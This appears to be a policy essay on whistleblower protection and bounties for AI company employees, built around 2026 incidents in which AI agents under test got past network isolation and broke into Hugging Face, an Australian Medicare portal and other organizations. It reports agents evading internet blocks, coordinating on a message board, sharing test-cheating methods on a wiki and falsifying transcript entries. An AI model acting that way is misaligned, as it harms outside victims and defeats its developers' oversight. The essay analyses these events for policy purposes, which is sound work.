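A reward may lead an insider to give a warning, but the warning prevents harm only if someone acts in time. Three incidents in 2026 show how much time there might be. In each, a developer was testing or training AI agents when the agents broke into another organization's computers. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer in many steps without a person directing each step.

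The time an insider had to give a warning runs from when someone in the company could have known of the unsafe condition to when the break-in happened. The dates when the developer and the victims learned of the break-in show whether anyone could have reported the break-in itself.

| Incident | Condition could be known inside | Event | Developer recognized it | Victims or authorities knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
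| Hugging Face | By May 26 | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16 |
| Australian Medicare portal | By June 18 | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10, by email |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | From April | From April | By July 30 | By July 30, through public disclosure |

### Six weeks of signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

During a test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The test checks whether a model can find and use security weaknesses. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

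According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the problems began on May 8, when an agent in a training run tried and failed to get around a block on internet access. By May 26 other agents had succeeded, and around then an internal team saw agents using a shared message board and reaching the internet against the rules. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

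After an outage, responders discovered on July 5 that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began on July 11. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

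Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced it on July 16, and by then the company had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on July 19, OpenAI found evidence on July 20 linking its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives a similar sequence, citing people familiar with the investigation.

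An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found signs that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May 13. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* quotes him as saying that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July intrusion. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but the researchers thought the probing went further than the company had described.

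### Twelve weeks before Australia heard about Medicare

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into the statistics portal of Australia's national health insurance system, which is also called Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. By August 12, OpenAI had searched its records of past tests and training and recorded the break-in, but it did not tell the Australian government for another four weeks.

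On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of it on September 19.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's delay when he made the breach public. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the break-in (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

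### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its own cases on July 30. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Meta reported such break-ins in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

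At least three months therefore passed between the first misconfigured test and the disclosure. An engineer could in principle have found the mistake on the first day by checking how the test was set up. But a bounty can only prompt people to disclose what they know, and a mistake that someone could have found is not always one that anyone knew about.

### Reporting a condition instead of an event

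No bounty could have led an OpenAI employee to report the Hugging Face intrusion on July 12, because nobody at the company had noticed it. Nobody there knew about the Medicare break-in either until OpenAI searched its records. From August 12 an insider could have told the Australian government, and the agency might then have closed the portal a month earlier. That would have kept other intruders out but could not have prevented the original break-in.

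The condition that allowed the Hugging Face intrusion was easier to see. OpenAI's staff knew that some tests ran with safeguards off, and one team had seen agents escape the isolation that was supposed to make this safe. OpenAI also monitored the reasoning that agents write down as they work, but it concentrated on internal coding and gave less attention to research tests. An insider who put these facts together could have reported a dangerous test that nobody was watching closely enough.

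Such a report would have been hard to judge. Developers have a good reason to turn off safeguards, since testing with them on may understate what a model can do. As of May, the escapes had also caused no known damage. If officials halted every test run without safeguards, they would stop a lot of useful safety research.

But officials could have asked for better monitoring instead of a halt. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company already knew what to look for when it made it. If the estimate is roughly right, a modest change to monitoring in June could have prevented the intrusion.

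A report on May 26 would have given officials 46 days to act before the intrusion, and a report of the alert on June 27 would have given them 14. If an insider had learned on July 8 that agents were back online and reported it that day, officials would have had 3 days. The chip bill allows officials 60 days just to decide whether a report is credible. For a report made on May 26, that period would have ended on July 25, four days after OpenAI announced its role in the intrusion.

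Services Australia took the portal offline less than six days after receiving OpenAI's email. At that speed, a report on June 27 would have been early enough to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion, but a report on July 8 would not. An employee's tip would probably take longer to confirm, because Services Australia had the developer's own description of the weakness.

### What employees are known to have objected to

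Two OpenAI employees emailed warnings to top executives months before the intrusion, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers said no additional security measures followed.

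The Times saw the messages but did not name the employees. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

The emails are evidence of a warning about monitoring, but they do not show that either employee knew agents had reached the internet or expected them to attack Hugging Face or any other company. OpenAI's account of the decision to let the test continue on June 27 mentions no objection. The accounts of the Medicare and Anthropic incidents also do not describe an employee who knew of the danger and objected.

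These two employees had already spoken up without a reward, as Boisjoly had before the Challenger launch, but the people they told wanted to keep to a schedule. A bounty might have encouraged them to take the same emails to an outside official, which would have helped if that official could require better monitoring.

OpenAI could have addressed some of what went wrong without an outsider. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. A different team had seen the board in May. A reliable way to pass that observation to the leaders would have cost OpenAI very little.

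Speaking to outsiders can also be risky after an incident is public. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to the incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR. He says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was part of his job.

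OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The former employees say their dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak.

### Fast and slow failures

The three break-ins happened quickly, and the victims could repair most of the damage. Other AI failures may unfold over years or cause irreparable damage, which changes what an insider's disclosure can achieve.

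| AI failure | Speed | Can anyone undo the harm? | What disclosure could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False safety claims to a government buyer | Months or years | Mostly, if the harm is financial | Stop further payments and recover earlier ones |
| Unsafe health advice to users | Months or years | Not for people already injured | Protect the users who have not yet been hurt |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Days | Mostly | Prevent it if the condition is reported early; otherwise help the victim respond |
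| Theft of a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus | Possibly hours | No | Prevent it, but only if the report comes first |

The False Claims Act is best suited to false safety claims, as in the earlier example of the AI system that summarizes veterans' medical records, because the government can still recover its money years later.

When an AI system harms users slowly, an insider has time to report the event as well as the condition behind it. Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells people to stop taking a drug they need, and this causes two serious injuries a month. If a regulator gets the company to fix the chatbot one month after an insider's report, two more people are hurt. If the fix takes 38 months, the median length of qui tam cases in which the government intervened, 76 more are hurt. The insider's report is equally good in both cases, so most of the difference depends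 on how quickly officials act.

Disclosure can still help the victim after a fast intrusion. Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing where the agents came from. When OpenAI contacted it on July 20, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found they were probably investigating the same incident. An earlier call could have saved Hugging Face some of the investigation. Disclosure would also have helped Australia, where the portal stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the break-in.

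Once thieves have copied a dangerous model, a warning can only help others prepare for how the thieves might use it, so a report about weak security before the theft is more useful.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who say employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about poor security since before late 2022. The employees argued that foreign governments and other outsiders could obtain sensitive details of the company's technology fairly easily. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The charge does not show that anyone stole a model, and OpenAI said its recent actions proved its security program was working.

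### What can change in 38 months

Long delays are especially harmful when the technology is changing quickly. METR tracks this change by estimating each model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon had therefore grown at least 270-fold in about 38 months, doubling at least once every five months on average.

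The 38-month median for qui tam cases happens to be the same length. If an insider had sued over a safety test when GPT-4 came out and her case had taken the median time, it would have ended after METR had begun running short of tasks hard enough for the newest models. A settlement could still have repaid the government, but it would have come too late to affect how the company tested most of the models it released in the meantime.

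A model with a 16-hour horizon fails about half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours, though it may work much faster than a person. METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear criteria for success, so a model may do much worse at messier work. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon measures a model's ability, not how likely it is to do damage.

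Even so, a rise this large can make an old safety finding misleading. OpenAI designed its test environment around the threat as it understood it at the time, and its agents found ways out that the company had not foreseen. Inspectors who approve a company's isolation measures in January may need to check them again in June if the company is by then testing a more capable model. An insider who raises the same concern twice may therefore have a better case the second time.

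### Repairable damage and voluntary disclosure

These incidents could suggest that a bounty is unnecessary. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, and it could replace stolen credentials. In Australia, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". The agents did copy private code from Hugging Face, which a payment cannot undo, but this was far from a catastrophe.

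The companies also disclosed these incidents without anyone collecting a reward. The Australian government learned of the Medicare break-in from OpenAI, which had found it by searching its own records. OpenAI gave the investigators from METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted records of its agents' work.

A badly designed bounty could give companies less reason to search for old break-ins, if each one they found led to a large fine. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem. They knew that a critical report might make developers less willing to invite outside researchers, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by lowering the fine for a company that finds and reports an incident promptly, as the False Claims Act already does for companies that report their own violations.

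Voluntary disclosure has been slow and incomplete. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized for the company's handling of the Medicare breach. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion also left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI set the investigation's scope.

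An incident on a German programming wiki is better evidence that a reward might have helped. Independent researchers found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site and used it to share ways to cheat on tests. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith.

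If the employees' account is accurate, people inside OpenAI knew about an event that the public didn't know about. A bounty could have given one of them a reason to disclose it sooner, and other websites could then have checked for similar activity. Earlier disclosure might not have stopped the edits. The researchers found that the edits ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that staff had already intervened.

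### When AI agents are the only witnesses

Paying employees to report problems does little when the only witnesses are AI agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while OpenAI remained unaware of the attack. The agents' records are then the main evidence, and someone has to preserve and read them, but they can be unreliable. Agents had falsified entries, though only on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI tools that were often wrong. Nolan reports that OpenAI found its Astra model's written reasoning much less revealing about possible misbehavior. A bounty could still reward an employee who finds evidence in the records, or an outsider who finds traces on a public website, as Wiedermann-Moeller did, but he found them months after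 the agents had left them. To catch an intrusion that lasts three days, a company needs automatic monitoring and someone on duty who can stop the test. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

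## Reporting law for AI company employees and the power to act on a report

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could have taken their emails to a government official. Whether that would have helped depends on their legal protection from retaliation, any payment for the risk they took, and the official's power to stop the tests. As of early December 2026, California protects some AI employees who report grave dangers, and a bill in Congress would protect many more. Neither the law nor the bill pays employees for reporting or lets an official halt a test.

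### Whom California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It prohibits these developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has the power to address it.

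A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who maintains servers probably does not, even if she sees AI agents escaping from a test. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law.

The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger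 exists, but someone who saw OpenAI's agents reach the internet in May 2026 might still have struggled to explain why she expected harm on that scale.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about those risks. A covered employee can report a breach of these duties without showing that 50 people are in danger, which may make reporting easier.

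In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company that finds its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, releases it with weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. When they wrote, it was unclear whether this broke any law. A safety employee in California could now report the false statements as a violation. But employees have little to report if their company makes few commitments in its framework.

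If a developer fires a covered employee, she has to show only that her report contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her even without the report. A judge can grant her temporary relief before the case ends, and an appeal doesn't suspend that relief.

This burden of proof matters because employers usually give another reason for their actions. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

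SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most types of incident count only if they have caused harm. Theft of a model, for example, counts if it leads to someone's injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even without harm, if it does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so it may not have met the definition.

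Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. From January 2027, the attorney general must also report each year on the employee warnings the office has reviewed. These reports should show whether anyone is using the law.

### The bill in Congress

Federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Private-sector employees have a patchwork of laws, mostly tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend the government-employee standard to people who work on AI. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, when they report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member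 of Congress.

The bill protects reports about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger, so an employer could argue that it was still responding. It separately protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art model. Under that second provision, the engineer in the earlier examples, who knows that outsiders could copy her company's model, would not need to show how dangerous a theft would be.

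Under the bill, an employer that retaliated would have to give the whistleblower her job back, pay double her lost wages with interest, and compensate her for other losses, including legal costs. She would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. OSHA, which is part of the department, had no power to inspect the Titan's hull, and the bill would not give it any power over an AI test either.

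The bill has wide support. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups behind a letter endorsing it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on November 5 and confirms that it offers no reward.

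The defense bill may be the amendment's best chance, since Congress has passed one every year for half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version the full House had passed by mid-October with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. In early December, negotiators were close to releasing a final text. They had cleared three measures on chip exports for inclusion, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). The three did not include the bill that would reward reports of illegal chip exports, and it was still unclear whether the whistleblower amendment had survived.

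A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 and hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would expand incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. Neither account mentions a bounty.

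The FRONTIER Act could also change what California's law does. Trahan's office told Saxena that the original bill would replace state frontier-safety laws with federal rules, while the rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict. Any of these bills that fails to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### The European channel

The European Commission has more power over a dangerous model than California's attorney general has under SB 53. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and ask the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

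The Commission's AI Office also takes reports directly from insiders. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for lawmakers, describes the office's channel as the world's first to specialize in AI (Ganz and Koch, 2026). The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects people who learn of a breach through their work. It requires the authorities it covers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but it does not provide a bounty.

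These rules help an employee in Paris more than one in San Francisco. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an American court would be unlikely to apply it to a dismissal in California. The AI Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when many of the dangers arise.

### Contracts that discourage a first call

In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements that would have barred them indefinitely from criticizing the company, even over facts already public. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the company shares or similar rights they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and said it wouldn't enforce the terms.

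The federal bill would make such contracts unenforceable against someone who makes a protected report. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this helps an employee only after she has reported. While she is still deciding, she may not know that her contract can't be enforced, or may fear a lawsuit even if she expects to win it. They cite a March 2026 federal audit that found sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable.

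They recommend copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which prohibits companies from imposing agreements that impede reports, even if the agreements never silence anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but its $1 million penalties don't apply to that ban, so an employee may have to enforce it herself.

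Immigration rules can also discourage reporting. Ganz and Koch point out that many AI employees depend on their employer for a visa. If they lose their jobs after reporting a danger, they may have to leave the country before a court hears their case. The guide proposes letting them stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their report.

Some of the people who test AI models for dangerous behavior are academics and volunteers with no employment contract. The developer controls their access and can close their accounts if they find something embarrassing. SB 53 protects only employees, and the federal bill covers only people the company pays. The SEC, by contrast, pays outsiders for useful information.

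A ban on retaliation would be harder to write for these testers, because a developer needs to be able to close the account of someone who uses a test as cover for an attack. Lawmakers could bar the developer from cutting off a tester for reporting to officials, but still let it act on other breaches of its terms.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the agreement, although he expected this to cost him nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal.

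Kokotajlo's choice shows that some people will speak without a reward, even at great cost. The amount he risked is a rough guide to what a reward would have to offset for someone less willing to lose the money. The Justice Department's new program for fraud tips pays at most $30,000 when prosecutors file charges, or 1.5 percent of what he put at risk. If California gave an insider 30 percent of the largest penalty under SB 53, she would receive $300,000. The penalty would have to be nearly $7 million for a 30 percent share to match his equity.

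An employee who speaks out while still employed can also lose her salary. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An engineer with that income and $2 million in vested equity would lose about $3.1 million if a report cost her the equity and two years' pay.

Let *L* be her loss, *a* the share of it that she expects the law to restore, and *q* her chance of receiving a reward. Ignoring delay and any dislike of risk, the reward that leaves her no worse off is

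*R* = (1 − *a*)*L*/*q*

If she has a one-in-three chance of a reward and no protection, the reward would have to be about $9.3 million. If she expects protection to restore 80 percent of her loss, about $1.9 million is enough. Good protection therefore makes an effective bounty much cheaper, and the employer that punished her pays to restore her loss.

It is unclear whether the federal bill would restore equity. Double back pay for two years would be about $2.2 million if a court counted her yearly equity as pay, and $1.0 million to $1.2 million if it did not. A court might also treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. The company often decides when employees can sell such shares, so it could pressure her without firing her or taking anything back. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the bill explicitly listing taking back equity as a form of retaliation.

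### Protection with and without a bounty

Bullock and Arnold, who wrote about the federal bill for LawAI, argue that protecting whistleblowers places only a light burden on companies. A company can comply by not punishing people who lawfully report dangers, and it can still release its models on schedule. It doesn't have to follow any particular safety practice. They note that some commentators who usually resist AI regulation, including the investor Martin Casado, reacted favorably to SB 53. The bill also limits protected reports to those made to officials and people inside the company, which makes it harder for a disgruntled employee to pass trade secrets to a competitor.

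A bounty would cost more to run than a ban on retaliation because the government would have to fund the payments and hire people to reject false claims. Companies that tolerate a ban might also lobby against large payments to their own staff. A bounty would also give employees more reason to exaggerate their reports.

But Bullock and Arnold's evidence for the value of whistleblowers is partly evidence for bounties. They cite the SEC's program, which had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Those people had both protection from retaliation and the prospect of a large payment, so the program's success doesn't show that protection alone would have been enough.

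The website Extinction Bounties proposes that the law pay insiders directly. The strongest reason to do so is that protection from retaliation can at best put an employee back where she was, possibly years later. She might win her case and still find that no other AI company will hire her. Evidence from the False Claims Act also suggests that rewards encourage people to sue even when they are already protected. Relators who had protection sued somewhat more often when their likely rewards rose, though that evidence concerns fraud.

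For AI employees, protection is a better place to start than a bounty. It removes part of the loss a bounty would otherwise have to cover, and it also helps people who would be insulted by an offer of money. A bounty could then be worth adding for employees who lose things a court cannot restore. Ganz and Koch consider an agency that can act on whistleblowers' reports equally important, and neither protection nor a bounty provides one.

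### A warning on Monday about a test on Friday

Suppose a safety engineer at a large California AI developer learns on Monday that the company will test an unreleased model's hacking abilities on Friday, with the model's safeguards off. Agents have escaped from the test environment before, and nobody will be watching it overnight.

Her managers can cancel the test in minutes. SB 53 protects her if she tells them, as long as she reasonably believes that the danger is catastrophic or that the company has broken its duties. She can also use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide. But the company has to update her only once a month, and its directors don't have to see her report until the end of the quarter. If her managers care more about the schedule than the danger, as the OpenAI executives apparently did, she has to report outside the company.

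On Tuesday she could call the California attorney general, with the same protection. If she believes the agents might break into one company's servers, that danger may fall short of SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She could instead point to the company's promise in its framework to monitor such tests. But SB 53 protects reports that a developer "has violated" its duties, and on Tuesday the company could reply that it hasn't broken the promise yet.

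The attorney general has no deadline for answering her and no power under SB 53 to stop the test. The office can pass her report to the governor or to federal officials, and it can sue for penalties after a violation. It might ask a judge for an emergency order under another law, but it would have to build a technical case in three days.

SB 53 also protects a report to a federal authority but again sets no deadline for a reply. If the federal bill passed, the employee would also be protected if she told any member of Congress, and she would not need to expect a catastrophe. A senator could call the company's chief executive on Wednesday, and the call might work, but the senator could not order anyone to stop. If the company fired her that day, she might have to wait six months before taking her claim to court.

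She could also write to the EU's AI Office. If it followed the directive's timetable, it could acknowledge her message the following Monday, three days after the test. But the Commission would probably have no authority over a test of an unreleased model in California.

| Whom she tells | Is she protected? | Deadline for a response | Can they halt the test by Friday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers or internal channel | Yes, if SB 53 covers the danger | Monthly update from the internal channel | Yes, if they choose to |
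| California attorney general | Yes, if SB 53 covers the danger | None | Not under SB 53 |
| Federal agency | Yes, if SB 53 covers the danger; more broadly if the federal bill passes | None | Not under SB 53 or the federal bill |
| Member of Congress | Clearly only if the federal bill passes | None | No |
| EU AI Office | Doubtful for an employee in California | Seven days to acknowledge, three months for feedback | Very unlikely |
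| Journalist | Not under SB 53 or the federal bill | None | No, but publicity might |

Going to a journalist might be the engineer's fastest option. Press coverage made OpenAI back down over Kokotajlo's equity when the law offered him little help. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international standards protect public disclosure of an urgent danger, but they don't recommend that protection for American law because it would be unprecedented. That leaves the engineer without protection for the outside report that may have the best chance of stopping the test.

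If she does nothing and the agents injure someone on Friday, only then do the company's reporting duties begin. It has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an authority if more people are in imminent danger.

### How aviation officials stop a flight

The FAA can ground aircraft immediately when it finds an emergency. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them, and the first returned to service about three weeks later.

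An official with this kind of authority could have halted Friday's test on Tuesday and let it go ahead once someone had checked the isolation and arranged overnight monitoring. But besides the legal power to give orders, the FAA has engineers who know the aircraft, mandatory reports of serious faults from airlines, and inspectors who can look for a loose panel. No American agency has comparable knowledge of developers' test environments. Ganz and Koch therefore recommend that any agency receiving AI reports have ready access to technical experts.

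Officials can also fail to use the power they have. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the model keep flying. Another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after many other countries had done so.

According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the US government to have the authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky AI models. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders for use. If lawmakers used that definition, the authority would not cover the engineer's case. To be useful, it would have to cover what developers do inside their own companies, since the 2026 break-ins also happened during testing and training.

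### Mistakes and favoritism

An official who has to decide in a day will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier example, a month's pause cost a developer $300 million, so a three-day halt would cost about $30 million. If nine out of ten halts proved unnecessary, needless delays would cost $270 million for every real danger stopped. That would be a reasonable price for preventing the theft of a model that could help someone make a virus, but not for preventing an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim could repair most of the damage. For smaller dangers, officials could require the company to have someone watch the test, which would cost far less than delaying it.

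Rapid powers are also open to abuse. A competitor could encourage a false tip just before a rival's release, or an official could halt one company's work and overlook the same danger at another. American officials have recently been willing to intervene in a technology company's affairs. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the chip maker Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive after he resigned over a scandal.

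As a safeguard, aviation law gives an airline or pilot whose certificate the FAA suspends in an emergency 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must decide within five days. Under a similar rule for AI, if officials halted a developer's test on a Wednesday, the developer could have an independent ruling by the following Wednesday.

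A time limit on halts would help too. The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares without a hearing, but only for up to ten business days. An official who wanted to harm a company could still renew a short order repeatedly, so lawmakers could require a judge to approve any extension. Ganz and Koch propose that agencies publish anonymized figures on the reports they receive, how long each takes to handle and what comes of it. If an agency also published its halts, outsiders could see whether it kept stopping tests that turned out to be safe.
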